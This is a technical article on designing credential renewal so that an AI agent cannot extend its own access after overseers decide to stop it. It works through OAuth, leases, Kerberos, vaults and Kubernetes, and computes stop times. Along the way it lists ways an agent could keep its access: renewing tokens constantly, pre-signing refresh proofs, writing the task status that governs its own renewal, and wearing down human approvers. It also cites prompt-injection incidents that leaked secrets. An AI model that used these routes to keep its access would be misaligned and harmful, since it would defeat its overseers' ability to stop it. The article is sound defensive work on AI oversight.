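# Keeping credential renewal out of an AI agent's control

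## Expiring credentials and who can renew them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as running commands, querying databases, sending email and calling other companies' services. Most of those services require a credential, which is anything they accept as proof that the caller may act, such as a password, key, certificate or token (a string that one server issues and other servers recognise). Without credentials, an agent can still compute on its own machine but can do very little on anyone else's.

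Many credentials have a time to live (TTL), set by the issuer, after which services reject them. Overseers can stop an agent by letting its access expire, without having to find and kill its process. But useful jobs often outlast a short TTL, so something has to renew the credential while the work is legitimate. If the agent can do this itself, expiry no longer limits its access. Designs that keep renewal out of the agent's control therefore separate the holder, the agent that uses the credential, from the renewer, the person or system able to bring about renewal.

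### Access tokens, refresh tokens and leases

Much of the vocabulary comes from OAuth 2.0, the standard by which a person gives one application limited access to an account with another. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) gives the example of a user who wants a printing service to fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site. If she shares her password, the printing service can access everything in the account, and she can revoke that access only by changing the password, which also cuts off any other application that uses it. Under OAuth, she approves the request at an authorization server, which issues the printing service an access token, a string that represents a specific scope of access and lifetime. The printing service presents the token with each request for a photo. Access tokens usually last minutes or hours.

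The authorization server may also issue a refresh token, a longer-lived credential used only to obtain new access tokens. The printing service sends it only to the authorization server, never to the photo site.

A lease is a permission with a fixed term that lapses unless someone extends it, and a token is often the proof of that permission. *Capability Leases for AI Agents That Need Temporary Access* (2026), a blog post with sample code, gives an example of a lease for an agent. It names a single run of the agent, allows that run to create and check releases of one service in a test environment, and records the issue time (12:00), the expiry time (12:12), who approved it and why. The code that issues these leases cuts any longer request down to 15 minutes.

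Expiry works on an uncooperative agent because the service enforces it. When a request arrives, the service compares the token's expiry time with its own clock and rejects the request if the time has passed. The agent doesn't have to receive or obey a message, and access ends even if the overseers lose the network altogether. A shutdown signal, by contrast, needs a working connection to the right machine. Revocation, which cancels a credential before it expires, has to be communicated to every service that might accept the credential. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, calls that problem largely unsolved where agents pass authority on to other agents.

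An expired credential cuts an agent off only from the services that check it. An agent whose cloud token has lapsed can still edit files in its sandbox, the closed environment in which it runs. If the agent reaches its language model through a hosted interface that requires a key, letting that key lapse also stops the agent's reasoning.

Renewal means any step that leaves the agent with working access beyond the original expiry, whether by extending a lease, refreshing a token or issuing a new one. OAuth also lets an application request an access token using its own registered name and password, without a refresh token. An operator who hides the refresh token from an agent but leaves it that password has therefore done little to prevent renewal.

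### Who asked for the extension in the older designs

Leases entered distributed computing as a way to keep copies of files up to date. A workstation without a disk fetches its files from a server. Keeping a local copy avoids fetching the file again, but the copy is out of date as soon as somebody changes the original. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed that the server attach a short lease to each copy. While the lease runs, the server lets nobody write to the file without the leaseholder's approval. If the leaseholder has crashed or lost its connection, the server waits for the lease to expire and then allows the write.

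In their example, a workstation holds a ten-second lease on a typesetting program. If a user starts the program again after five seconds, the workstation uses its local copy immediately. After ten seconds, it must first ask the server to extend the lease. Anyone installing a new version must wait until every leaseholder approves or, if one is unreachable, until its lease expires.

A permission can be extended every ten seconds without adding much server traffic. If a client reads files at a rate R and can use the lease for t seconds, each extension request covers 1 + Rt reads, so extension traffic falls by that factor compared with checking every read. Gray and Cheriton measured 0.864 reads a second on their own operating system, V, which gives a factor of about 9.6 for a ten-second term. With that term, total server traffic was only 4.5 per cent above the level for a lease that never expires.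 The result still matters for agents because the usual complaint about short-lived credentials is the overhead of renewing them so often.

Ordinarily the client chose when to request a lease extension. It could ask ahead of time, and would then keep renewing even while idle. But Gray and Cheriton made an exception for installed files, the commands and libraries that every machine reads and hardly anyone changes. The server broadcast extensions for these to all clients at intervals, without waiting for requests. To change such a file, the server left its lease out of the next broadcast and waited for the term to lapse, without needing a reply from any client. This was meant to improve performance by sparing the server from contacting hundreds of machines, but the structure also suits an overseer of agents, because the party that may need to end access is also the one that renews it.

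Gray and Cheriton's lease design relied on the holder being honest. They claimed correctness under crashes and lost messages, but excluded Byzantine failures, in which a component behaves arbitrarily. The workstation itself checked whether its lease was still valid before using the copy, so a workstation with a slow clock would keep using it after the lease expired. With an access token, the service makes that check, so it can stop a holder that tries to continue.

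Needham and Schroeder published a protocol in 1978 that distributed keys with no way for them to expire. In 1981, Denning and Sacco pointed out that a stolen key therefore stayed useful, and recommended timestamps. Kerberos, a descendant of that protocol, proves the identity of users and programs on a network with tickets from a central server, the Key Distribution Center (KDC). Neuman (2005) explains in *Kerberos V5* why some tickets are renewable. A thief can use a stolen long-lived ticket until it expires. Short-lived tickets would avoid this, but a client that fetched a new one each time would need constant access to its long-term secret key, and losing that key would be worse than losing a ticket.

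Renewable tickets are the compromise, and they carry two expiry times. Before the first passes, the client presents the ticket to the KDC, which issues a replacement with a new session key and a later expiry. The second is the latest expiry that any replacement may have. Microsoft's documentation describes it as a limit on the cumulative lifetime of all instances of the ticket. At each renewal, the KDC may also check a list of tickets reported stolen and refuse if the ticket is on it.

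So this design defends against a thief and assumes the rightful holder is on the defenders' side. Neuman requires users and programs to keep their secret keys secret, which presumes that they want to. The outer limit likewise constrains only a thief who has the ticket but not the secret key, because the rightful holder can use that key to get a new ticket and start again.

OAuth exists largely to limit what applications can reach, but its design similarly assumes that an application's continued access is legitimate until somebody revokes the grant. The application that uses the access token also presents the refresh token. Hardt requires the authorization server to tie each refresh token to one application, and suggests replacing the token at every use so that the server can detect a theft when the thief and the rightful application both try to use the same token. These measures guard against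 leaks, but they don't stop an application from refreshing its own token for longer than the user would have liked.

Agents now take the application's place in this scheme. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting language models to outside tools, uses OAuth 2.1 for authorization, and South notes that long tasks may outlive their first access tokens and need a way to refresh them. But the agent that rightfully holds the credentials may itself be the risk. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) treat language models as "unreliable authorization subjects". They argue that an agent can be unreliable without being malicious. It reads web pages, emails and documents in which an outsider may have planted instructions, and it takes those in through the same channel as its user's requests.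 Its training also rewards a measurable stand-in for what its designers wanted, and agents sometimes learn to satisfy the stand-in while defeating the intention. Surapani and colleagues conclude that the authorization boundary belongs outside the component that the training optimises.

### Custody, triggering and deciding

"The agent can't renew" may mean several things. It may mean that the agent cannot read the secret that renewal requires (custody), that it cannot set a renewal going (triggering), or that it has no say in whether the renewal should happen (deciding). The older designs distribute these powers differently:

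| Design | Custody of the renewing secret | Triggering | Deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file lease, 1989 | no secret needed | client | file server, which grants no new lease while a write is waiting |
| Lease on installed files, 1989 | no secret needed | file server | file server |
| Kerberos renewable ticket | client | client | KDC, up to the final expiry time |
| OAuth refresh token | client | client | authorization server, relying on the user's earlier approval |

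Most practical effort goes into custody of credentials, which is worthwhile. For example, an operator can move the refresh token out of the agent's sandbox into a sidecar, a helper process that runs beside the agent and handles its credentials. The agent then can't copy the refresh token to another machine or use it after the job is over. But if the sidecar fetches a new access token whenever the old one is about to expire, the agent keeps its access for as long as the sidecar runs. This arrangement is a sound defence against theft, but it won't cut off the agent's access until somebody changes what the sidecar does.

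Who can request a renewal matters even when another machine decides whether to grant it. If that machine approves every well-formed request, whoever can send the request in effect decides. OAuth refreshes normally work this way: the server checks that the refresh token is valid and belongs to the application presenting it, then issues a new access token without asking the user again. An agent that can trigger renewal also controls its timing, so it can renew every few seconds and always have nearly a full term left when it is ordered to stop. It can also accumulate access tokens, since Hardt allows a refresh token to obtain additional ones as well as replacements. Where a person must approve each request, a persistent agent can keep sending them, and South warns that users who face streams of prompts begin to approve them by reflex.

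An agent can also regain control of renewal in a less visible way, by supplying the facts on which the decision rests. For example, a policy might renew access while a task is unfinished. The decision is made outside the agent if the task's status comes from a project manager or from a test that the agent can't edit, but the agent decides if it writes the status field itself. Surapani and colleagues raise this problem about access rules that weigh attributes of the request. When the surrounding software cannot supply trustworthy attributes, they write, a rule may rest on ones "produced by the very model it governs".

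Credential renewal has to happen outside the governed system, which is everything the agent can read, change or run: the model, the program that runs it, its sandbox and its tools. This boundary depends on what the agent can actually reach, not on how an architecture diagram labels the parts. A renewal script in a separate process is still inside if the agent has a command line under the same user account, because the agent can then run the script, edit its settings or read its memory. A script on another server is effectively inside if the agent is allowed to deploy code to that server.

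Keeping the means of renewal outside the governed system stops the agent from taking them. The trigger for renewal must also be outside, so that access ends if the overseers do nothing. If the agent can trigger renewal and approval is automatic, its access continues without any action from them. The decision to renew must also come from outside, because the reasons for stopping an agent are often reasons to doubt its judgement. An agent that has misread its task will sincerely report that the task needs more time.

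An expiring credential is meant for the occasions when an agent's training has failed. A well-trained agent will probably leave its credentials alone most of the time once someone tells it to stop, and Surapani and colleagues count such training as a useful filter that reduces how often models propose unauthorised actions. They don't accept it as the only control, because it makes compliance only probable and nobody can verify it against every input an adversary might devise.

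A job that runs around the clock on 15-minute tokens uses at least 96 of them a day, and no person will think carefully about that many approvals. In practice, a standing rule has to handle routine renewals, with a person able to switch it off. This still keeps renewal out of the agent's control as long as the agent can't affect the rule, the switch or the facts the rule depends on. The agent may still ask for more time by sending an extension request, which grants nothing by itself. People disagree about whether the agent may also renew on its own up to a fixed limit.

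### Stop times under four arrangements

The stop time is the longest an agent can keep acting after its overseers decide it should stop, and it depends on who renews the agent's tokens. Let t be the time of the decision, L the lifetime of each token and s the time the current token was issued. Suppose that the agent can get fresh access only in the way each arrangement describes, and that the overseers use no other means of stopping it.

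If the agent can renew its tokens without limit, it can replace each one before it expires, so the stop time has no bound. Even with five-minute tokens, the agent has permanent access.

If the agent renews up to a ceiling C, counted from the start of the job at time b, it can continue until b + C, so the stop time is b + C − t. This holds where the ceiling caps the expiry time of every token, as in Kerberos. If the ceiling caps only the time of the last renewal, the agent can renew just before it and gain up to one more token life. A limit on the length of each lease does not cap the total time. For example, the 15-minute maximum in the sample code for capability leases does not limit how many leases one agent may have in a row.

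If an outside renewer issues the tokens, it stops issuing them when the decision reaches it, and the current token expires at s + L. The stop time is the token's remaining life, s + L − t, plus a tolerance for clocks that disagree. Services commonly accept a token for a short while after it expires so that honest callers don't fail, and Kerberos hosts typically allow about five minutes of disagreement. Gray and Cheriton instead had the holder treat its lease as over slightly early, which is safer but depends on the holder to do so. The tolerance hardly matters for long tokens, but five minutes lengthens the worst case for a 15-minute token by a third.

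When a broker checks each call, the agent has no working credential of its own. The broker is a separate service that holds the real credential, looks up whether the agent may still act, and makes the call itself. Once the overseers withdraw permission, the agent's calls start failing within about one request, plus any time during which the broker reuses an earlier approval.

Suppose an agent begins a job at 08:00. Its tokens last 15 minutes, and any ceiling that applies is 24 hours. It gets a token at 10:00, and at 10:07 its overseers decide to stop it.

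| Arrangement | Stop time | When access ends |
|---|---|---|
| Agent renews without limit | unbounded | never, without some other action |
| Agent renews up to a ceiling | b + C − t = 21 h 53 min | 08:00 the next day |
| Outside renewer | s + L − t = 8 min, plus clock tolerance | 10:15, or 10:20 with a five-minute tolerance |
| Broker checks each call | about one request | when the call in progress at 10:07 finishes |

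The tokens in the first three rows have the same length, but the time the agent takes to stop ranges from eight minutes to forever. A token's TTL is therefore evidence that an agent will stop within that time only if the renewer is outside the agent's control. A ceiling on renewal is better than no limit, but on a day-long job it still leaves the agent most of a day. An overseer may be able to shorten that time by cancelling the agent's right to renew at the issuing server, as a KDC does when it refuses a ticket on its stolen list. The renewal decision then lies outside the agent, which stops as soon as it would with an outside renewer.

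None of these figures covers work that has already started elsewhere. A data-processing job that the agent launched at 10:05 on another company's servers may run until it finishes, as may a scheduled task or a queued bank transfer. Some services check a credential only when a connection opens, so the connection can outlast the token. *Capability Leases for AI Agents That Need Temporary Access* describes a related fault in revocation, in which a system may let the operator cancel a lease even though the tool never looks at the list of cancelled leases after its first check. The paper proposes checking on every operation that changes something, or keeping leases so short that revocation is rarely needed. Neither stops a job that is already running under somebody else's authority. A stop time measures how long the agent can make new calls, so the overseers have to look separately for work that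 earlier calls started.

Eight minutes may also be a long time for software. South describes an advertising agent that turns a single instruction into hundreds of calls within seconds, and argues that expiry by time alone suits such agents badly. At ten calls a second, an agent with eight minutes left can make 4,800 more. South suggests also limiting the number of uses, which puts a known limit on the damage even when revocation is slow. A token good for 50 calls allows at most 50, however fast the agent works. But the count limits nothing if the agent can issue itself another 50, just as a 15-minute expiry limits nothing if the agent can renew its own token.

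With an outside renewer it is possible to say what the stop time will be on average as well as at worst. Renewers don't usually wait for a token to expire before replacing it. They act at some fraction f of its life, such as the 80 per cent mark that Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, uses for the tokens it supplies to programs. A new token then arrives every fL minutes. If the decision to stop falls at a random moment in that cycle, the age of the current token is equally likely to be anything from 0 to fL, and averages fL/2. What remains averages

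L − fL/2 = L(1 − f/2).

For 60-minute tokens renewed at 80 per cent of their lifetime, the average time left when the decision is made is 60 × 0.6 = 36 minutes, with a range from 12 minutes just before a renewal to 60 just after one. Renewing at the last moment (f = 1) would lower the average to 30 minutes. Renewing very early pushes it towards 60, so an agent that controls renewal gains by renewing constantly. The average assumes that the timing of the decision is independent of the renewal schedule and that the renewer learns of the decision immediately. If the overseers in the example had decided at 10:11 and the message had taken two minutes, a renewer working at 80 per cent would still have issued a new token at 10:12, valid until 10:27.

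Overseers who want an average of five minutes at the same 80 per cent need tokens that last about eight minutes and twenty seconds. The renewer then replaces the token every six minutes and forty seconds, or 216 times a day, which is little traffic compared with Gray and Cheriton's ten-second leases. But the old token has only a minute and forty seconds left when renewal starts, so if the renewer fails for two minutes at that point, the agent stops by accident.

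## Where refresh tokens and secrets are kept

Renewing an agent's access normally requires a secret, such as a refresh token, an application's password or a signing key. Keeping renewal out of the agent's control therefore starts with finding every copy of that secret, then working out who can read it and who can make another program use it.

### The OAuth refresh exchange

OAuth calls the application that uses the tokens the client. Hardt describes a client that sends its access token to a service with each request until the token expires and the service replies with an error. The client then sends a refresh request to the authorization server over an encrypted connection. The request contains:

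- a field that marks it as a refresh request;
- the refresh token;
- optionally, a list of the permissions wanted, which can't go beyond those the user originally approved;
- the client's registered identifier and password, if it has a password.

The server checks the password and confirms that it issued this refresh token to this client and that the token is still valid. It then returns a new access token with its lifetime in seconds, which is 3600 in Hardt's example. The reply may also include a new refresh token, in which case the client must discard the old one. If the refresh token has expired, has been revoked, or belongs to a different client, the server returns an error instead.

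The authorization server sees only the refresh token and the password, so whoever can present them is the renewer.

Hardt distinguishes confidential clients, which run on a guarded server and can keep a password secret, from public clients, such as phone apps and code running in a browser, which can't. A coding agent installed on a developer's laptop is normally a public client. Its identifier isn't secret, so the refresh token alone is enough to renew its access unless the authorization server adds a further check.

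A refresh token can also give an agent more permissions than its access token does. Suppose a user has approved reading and writing, and the operator gives the agent a read-only access token but leaves the refresh token within its reach. If the agent sends a refresh request that lists no permissions, the server treats it as a request for everything the user approved.

Refresh requests and ordinary requests go to different servers, so separate programs can make them. Hardt allows a client to consist of several components with different levels of security. One component can hold the refresh token and password on a guarded server and pass only access tokens to the agent. It has to extract the access token from the authorization server's reply, because any new refresh token arrives in the same message. If a renewal script saves the whole reply to a file in the agent's workspace, it exposes the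 new refresh token to the agent too.

### Six places to keep the secret

Reading the secret and getting another program to use it are each enough to renew, so the table covers both.

| Where the secret is | Can the agent read it? | Can the agent use it without reading it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's context | yes | it has no need to |
| A file or environment variable in the sandbox | yes | it has no need to |
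| The program running the model | often, if the agent's commands run under the same user account | yes, if a tool call can make the program refresh |
| An operating-system keychain | yes, if the keychain releases the secret to programs the agent starts | yes, if the agent can run a program that has access |
| A separate vault | no, if the vault hands out only short-lived tokens | yes, if the vault accepts requests from the agent's side |
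| Hardware | no | yes, if the chip signs for the agent's processes |

A model's context is the text it processes when it chooses its next action. A secret enters the context when a user pastes it into the conversation or a tool prints it. The agent can then include the secret in any command or message, including one that an outsider has tricked it into sending.

Files and environment variables (settings that a program inherits when it starts) are barely safer, because an agent with a command line can print them. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) reviews five incidents from 2025 and 2026 involving agents' or developers' credentials. In one, malicious versions of the software package Nx collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, using the AI command-line tools already installed there to search for them. In another, an attacker hijacked several coding agents by writing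 instructions into the title of a pull request (a proposed change to a codebase), and the agents leaked secrets from their own environment.

Many of these exposed secrets never need renewing. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source Model Context Protocol servers, in which 53 per cent relied on static API keys or personal access tokens and only 8.5 per cent used OAuth. An agent with a static key that never expires keeps its access until somebody cancels the key.

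Keeping the secret in the program that runs the model keeps it out of the model's context. But that program commonly runs the agent's commands under its own user account, which leaves the secret inside the governed system. Ganesan describes attacks in which crafted branch names leaked tokens, and others in which settings files in a code repository switched off the agent's safety prompts. Even a program that hides the secret well may refresh an expired token automatically when a tool call fails, so the agent can renew its access just by continuing to work.

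A keychain is the operating system's store for passwords. It encrypts them on disk and releases them to programs run by the logged-in user, sometimes after prompting for approval. This protects the passwords well if someone steals the laptop, but an agent that runs commands as that user may get the same access as the user's other programs. If the keychain prompts first, a person can approve or refuse the renewal, at least until they turn off the prompt.

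A vault is a service on another machine that stores secrets and issues short-lived credentials in exchange for proof of identity. The agent can't read a refresh token stored there. But the agent's side still needs a credential to access the vault, so it matters who renews that credential.

A security chip can generate a private key and sign messages with it without ever releasing it, so software can't copy the key. But anyone allowed to send it messages can still get signatures, and can renew the credential if the authorization server requires only a signature.

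To keep an agent from reading or using a secret, the vault or chip that holds the secret must take its instructions from a renewer outside the governed system and refuse the agent's requests once the overseers stop approving them.

### Rotation and tokens tied to a key

Authorization servers have two standard defences against stolen refresh tokens. The IETF, the standards body that publishes OAuth, requires servers to use at least one for public clients, which have no password to send with the token.

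One safeguard is refresh-token rotation, in which the server replaces the token at every use, as Hardt suggests. Suppose a sidecar holds refresh token R1 and the agent secretly copies it. The sidecar refreshes and receives R2. When the agent later presents R1, the server detects the reuse. It can't tell whether the thief or the rightful client sent R1, so it revokes R2 as well. This cuts off the agent's own supply of tokens until the sidecar obtains a new approval.

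Refresh token rotation doesn't restrain a legitimate client, and it can also fail against a thief when overseers try to stop the agent. Suppose the agent has copied the sidecar's current refresh token, and the overseers tell the sidecar to stop renewing. Nobody else is using the token now, so the agent can keep refreshing without triggering reuse detection. Overseers who stop an external renewer should therefore also revoke the refresh token at the authorization server.

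The IETF recommends that refresh tokens expire after a period without use. This disables tokens no one uses anymore, but an agent that refreshes regularly never reaches the limit.

The other defence is a sender-constrained token, which works only together with a particular cryptographic key. Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, define one way to do this:

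1. The client creates a private key, which it keeps, and a matching public key.
2. With its token request, it sends a signed proof containing the public key, the address and type of the request, the time and a unique number.
3. The server checks the signature and ties the access token to that public key. For a public client, it ties the refresh token to the key as well.
4. Each later request needs a new proof signed with the same private key. When the client uses an access token, the proof must also include a fingerprint of that token.

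A thief who copies a refresh token but not the key it is tied to can't use the token. Fett and colleagues don't claim protection against hostile code running inside the client. They write that such code can't export a key held in hardware, but can keep producing valid proofs while the client is online. An agent that can use the client's key can do the same, so tying the token to the key doesn't stop the agent from renewing its credentials. It does stop the agent from renewing them on another machine, so the operator has only one machine to shut down.

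But shutting off the agent's use of the key may not end renewal at once, because the client chooses the time written in each proof and can sign proofs in advance. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who signs proofs on a bank computer and uses them later on another machine. An agent could do this with refresh requests. Suppose it holds a refresh token and signs one refresh proof for each hour of the next day before the operator cuts off its use of the key. Each hour, the agent can present the matching proof and get a new access token. That access token will work if the server ties only refresh tokens to keys, which the standard allows.

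If the server also ties access tokens to the key, the agent can't use the new access token, because using it requires a proof containing the token's fingerprint, which the agent couldn't have signed before the token existed. The server can also require each proof to include an unpredictable value it recently issued, so proofs signed in advance won't work.

If the renewer is outside the governed system and holds the key there, tying the refresh token to that key is useful because an agent that finds the token in a log or a backup can't use it.

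### Token exchange and Auth0's vault

Many agents need to reach several companies' services for one user. A vault can store the refresh token for each service so that the agent's operator doesn't have to. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines a kind of request that such a vault can use. The client sends the authorization server a token that identifies the user, and may add one that identifies the program acting for that user. The client also names the service it wants to reach, and the server returns a token for that service. In the paper's example, a front-end server exchanges a user's token for one that works at a back-end server and lasts one minute.

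A client can normally exchange the same token repeatedly until it expires, and the new token may outlive the old one. Jones and colleagues leave it to each server whether the old token's expiry affects the new one, and whether revoking the old one cancels the new one. They expect servers usually won't return a refresh token when a client is exchanging one temporary credential for another, but they allow it when work must continue after the original expires.

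Auth0, which sells login services, uses token exchange in its Token Vault product. When a user connects a Google or Slack account, Auth0 stores the provider's access and refresh tokens. The application running the agent holds an Auth0 access or refresh token instead. When the agent needs the user's calendar, the application exchanges its Auth0 token for a Google access token. Auth0 uses the stored Google refresh token to get new Google access tokens as needed.

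Someone who breaks into the application won't find Google refresh tokens, because the vault holds them. If the user revokes the connection, later exchanges for Google tokens fail until the user approves it again. But if the application holds an Auth0 refresh token instead, it can keep getting Auth0 access tokens for as long as that refresh token works, and it can exchange each of those for new Google tokens.

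Auth0's sample code puts this second refresh token in the program running the model. The code defines a calendar tool and gives it the Auth0 refresh token from the user's login session. The model never sees the token, but it can obtain fresh access by calling the tool. Auth0 notes that Token Vault doesn't handle approvals itself. Developers who want a person to decide can combine it with a separate feature that pauses a request until the user approves it on another device.

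Token Vault can also exchange an Auth0 access token instead of an Auth0 refresh token. If the agent can't get another Auth0 access token, it eventually loses access. For example, if its current Auth0 token has 10 minutes left and Google tokens last an hour, the agent can exchange it for a Google token just before it expires and keep reading the calendar for almost 70 minutes in total.

### Following the chain

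The same reasoning gives a general test for whether an agent's access will end without intervention. You start with the credential the agent presents to the service and identify what is used to replace it when it expires. If the agent can read that, or cause something else to use it, you identify what renews it in turn, and continue until you reach a credential that expires and that the agent can't renew. The agent's access ends some time after that credential expires. If there is no such credential, the agent can continue until someone cuts it off.

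The test also gives a worst-case stop time. Number the credentials upwards from the one the agent presents to the service, credential 0, and let credential n be the first that the agent can't renew. Let r be the time that credential n has left and Lᵢ the lifetime of each credential i below it. If each server issues full-length credentials whatever the expiry of the one above, the agent can make its last request at every level just before the deadline, and the stop time is at most

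r + Lₙ₋₁ + … + L₁ + L₀.

In the calendar example, n is 1, so the bound is 10 + 60 = 70 minutes. If every server makes each new credential expire no later than the one used to obtain it, the bound drops to r. An operator with a long chain can therefore shorten the stop time considerably by making every server apply this cap, without changing any token's normal lifetime.

Auth0's *Token Vault Privileged Worker*, an early-access product announcement, describes a version of Token Vault for agents that work in the background with no user logged in. The agent identifies itself with its own signing key or certificate, states which user and which connection it needs, and receives a new access token. Auth0 limits each worker credential to five connections and 20 scopes and refuses repeated copies of the same request. It can also restrict requests to known network addresses, and it requires a stated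 business purpose for the logs.

These restrictions limit what a thief could take, but they do much less against the agent itself. The agent works from an approved address, can sign new requests at will, and may write the business purpose itself. The chain of credentials behind the provider's access token starts with the worker's key, and a bare signing key has no expiry date. The agent can therefore renew its access indefinitely unless the operator holds the key somewhere else or cancels the worker's registration.

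An agent can also hold a refresh token without being able to renew its access indefinitely. *Delegated Refresh Tokens for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Zhu and Berg, 2026) proposes a way to do this for jobs that outlast the token that started them. Under the proposal, the authorization server checks its current policy at every refresh. When it issues the first refresh token, it also sets a final deadline that rotation can't extend. The agent keeps the secret and can trigger renewal, but the server decides whether to grant it. The document is a draft by two employees of the software company Atlassian and is not yet a standard.

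One of the draft's safeguards depends on the client, which must request a refresh token only for a particular task and revoke it when the task ends. The server never receives an identifier for the task, so it can't check either condition. If the agent controls the client, an operator can rely only on the server's policy checks and the deadline to stop it. The operator would also need to prevent the agent from using a refreshed access token to start a new exchange, since that could give it a new refresh token with a later deadline.

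### GitLab's token lifetimes

GitLab publishes the lifetimes of the tokens used by its Duo Agent Platform, which runs AI agents on software projects. A request passes through a series of authentication steps before it reaches the language model provider. The first three columns below come from GitLab, and the last lists what an overseer would need to find out.

| Token | Lifetime | When GitLab renews it | What decides whether the agent can renew it |
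|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Connector token, self-signed by the customer's GitLab installation | 1 hour | in each request | whether the agent's work causes these requests |
| Service access token from GitLab's customer portal | about 3 days | in an hourly job, when fewer than 2 days remain | who can run or change the job |
| OAuth access token | 2 hours | in each workflow | whether the agent can start a workflow |
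| Internal token for the workflow service | 1 hour | in each workflow, through a call named GenerateToken | who can make that call |
| Exchange token issued by GitLab's AI gateway | 1 hour | in each request | whether the agent's work causes these requests |

Four of the five tokens last two hours or less, but that doesn't ensure that an agent will stop within two hours if its overseers do nothing. If the agent's own activity produces the requests, it gets a new one-hour token each time it does something, so the one-hour expiry limits only someone who steals a token.

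The two-hour OAuth token might limit the agent's access to two hours if GitLab issues it once per workflow and the agent can't start another workflow. If the agent can start one by posting a comment or pushing code, it can get another two hours.

The service access token is the only one that a scheduled job renews, so its renewal doesn't depend on what the agent does. Switching off that job would be a slow way to stop anything, though. With a three-day token and an hourly check, the time remaining varies between about 47 and 72 hours, so if the operator switched off the job at a random moment, the token would last about two and a half more days on average. The token also appears to belong to the GitLab installation rather than to any one agent, so letting it lapse could cut off every agent there.

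GitLab gives these figures to describe its authentication and doesn't claim that an agent stops when a token expires. To stop an agent, overseers would have to act at the point where its tokens are issued. For the self-signed token, this means the installation's signing key and the rules about whose requests the installation will sign tokens for.

### Hardware keys and signed mandates

Ganesan's paper, dated November 2026, proposes a chain that ends with a person. In this design, the agent never holds a key that can obtain tokens. A separate program, the Agent Authenticator, keeps the keys in secure hardware, one for each pair of agent and service. The program runs outside the agent's user account or sandbox, and can run as a sidecar in the cloud.

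Before the agent's key can be used, a person signs a mandate with a passkey, the kind of credential people use to log in with a fingerprint or a phone. The mandate names the key, the services the agent may reach, the actions it may take, which actions need fresh approval each time, and an expiry date. To call a service, the agent asks the authenticator for a signature. The authenticator checks the request against the mandate and signs the request. The service then verifies the signature and issues a short-lived access token tied to the agent's key. No person is involved in these steps for routine actions.

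By the chain test, the agent can renew its access tokens, because it can trigger a signature whenever it needs one. It can't renew the mandate, which requires a passkey held by a person. If nobody revokes anything sooner, the stop time is at most the time left on the mandate plus the life of one access token. The design doesn't set the mandate's length, and one signed for a year would limit the agent very little. For cloud agents, Ganesan proposes keys that last for a single task.

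The design also stops an agent from getting more time by passing work to another agent. An agent may pass work on only if its mandate allows this, and the new mandate can't expire later than the original or permit anything more. The authenticator destroys the key before expiry if an administrator revokes a credential or the company's login system ends the user's session.

Ganesan grades how well a deployment protects its keys:

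| Level | Where the keys are |
|---|---|
| AL0 | in ordinary software |
| AL1 | in an operating system's key store without hardware isolation, or a cloud platform's own identity system |
| AL2 | in dedicated security hardware |
| AL3 | in a protected hardware environment that also isolates the agent's code |

A service could, for example, require AL2 and a person's approval before anyone publishes a software package. The levels mainly measure how hard it is to steal a key. An agent at AL2 can request signatures as freely as one at AL0, so its time limit comes from the mandate.

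The authenticator is meant to sign only for processes that it launched, but this check is weak on an ordinary computer. Ganesan acknowledges that most desktop operating systems can't prove which process requested a signature, and that an attacker with administrator rights can defeat the check. The check is also a defence against other programs on the same machine, and the agent passes it legitimately because the authenticator is supposed to sign for it.

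South warns that repeated prompts can wear people down. The agent's own software starts the registration that leads to a new mandate, so it could wear down the person who signs in this way. Ganesan limits the prompts to registration and the actions a mandate lists, and says that only user studies can show whether people read them carefully.

All of this is still a design, and Ganesan hasn't built a full authenticator or reported measurements of speed, usability or deployment. The security analysis is an informal argument, and formal verification is planned. Ganesan expects that the design would have blocked three of the five incidents and contained the other two. Those incidents concern stolen or misused credentials, and none involves an agent that kept renewing its access after its overseers wanted it to stop. The next planned step is a working version on Linux, macOS and one protected cloud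 environment.

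## Sidecars and platform services that renew for the agent

Ganesan's authenticator exists only as a design, but many agents on company servers already run next to a service that renews credentials for them. Cloud platforms developed these services for ordinary software, so that programmers would stop leaving permanent passwords in files. In each case, a process outside the workload (platform engineers' word for a running program, here the agent) proves its identity with a lasting secret or some other evidence. It obtains a short-lived credential, gives it to the workload, and gets a new one before it expires.

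How well a sidecar or platform service keeps renewal out of an agent's control depends on what the renewer uses to authenticate, and whether the agent can access it or call the renewer at will. It also depends on whether anything checks that renewal is still wanted, and what an operator must change to prevent the next renewal.

### Kubernetes service-account tokens

Kubernetes runs programs in containers, which are isolated packages of software, and groups containers that belong together into a pod. On every machine, or node, a program called the kubelet starts the pods and looks after them. Each pod has a service account, an identity meant for software, and uses a token to prove it to the API server, which controls the whole cluster. Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts* describes how the token gets there:

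1. When somebody creates a pod, the API server adds a volume (a folder that containers can share) and mounts it in every container.
2. The kubelet requests a token for that pod from the API server and writes it to the volume. By default the token lasts an hour.
3. The kubelet requests a replacement when the token has used 80 per cent of its life or is 24 hours old, and updates the file.
4. The program in the container rereads the file from time to time.

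The kubelet authenticates with the node's own credentials. Kubernetes' *Bound Service Account Tokens* (2019), the design document for this system, allows it to request tokens only for pods on its own node and requires each token to name its pod. A program inside a container normally can't read the node's credentials or make the kubelet renew early. The agent therefore neither holds the credentials used for renewal nor controls when renewal happens, unless its service account has permission to issue tokens itself. However, the kubelet renews the token because the pod exists, without checking whether the agent should still be working.

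Kubernetes has no command to cancel one of these tokens, so an operator who stops trusting a pod has to delete the pod. The API server then rejects the pod's tokens 60 seconds after the deletion timestamp, which is normally the time of the request plus the pod's shutdown grace period. With a 30-second grace period, a copied token stops working 90 seconds after the operator's command. Many pods belong to a controller that keeps a set number of them running. If the operator deletes only the pod, the controller starts another with a new token.

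Services outside the cluster may take longer to cut the agent off. Some check only a token's signature and expiry time, without consulting the API server, so they accept a deleted pod's token until it expires. Suppose the token lasts two hours and the kubelet replaces it after 96 minutes. A copy taken just before the deletion then has between 24 and 120 minutes left, and 72 on average.

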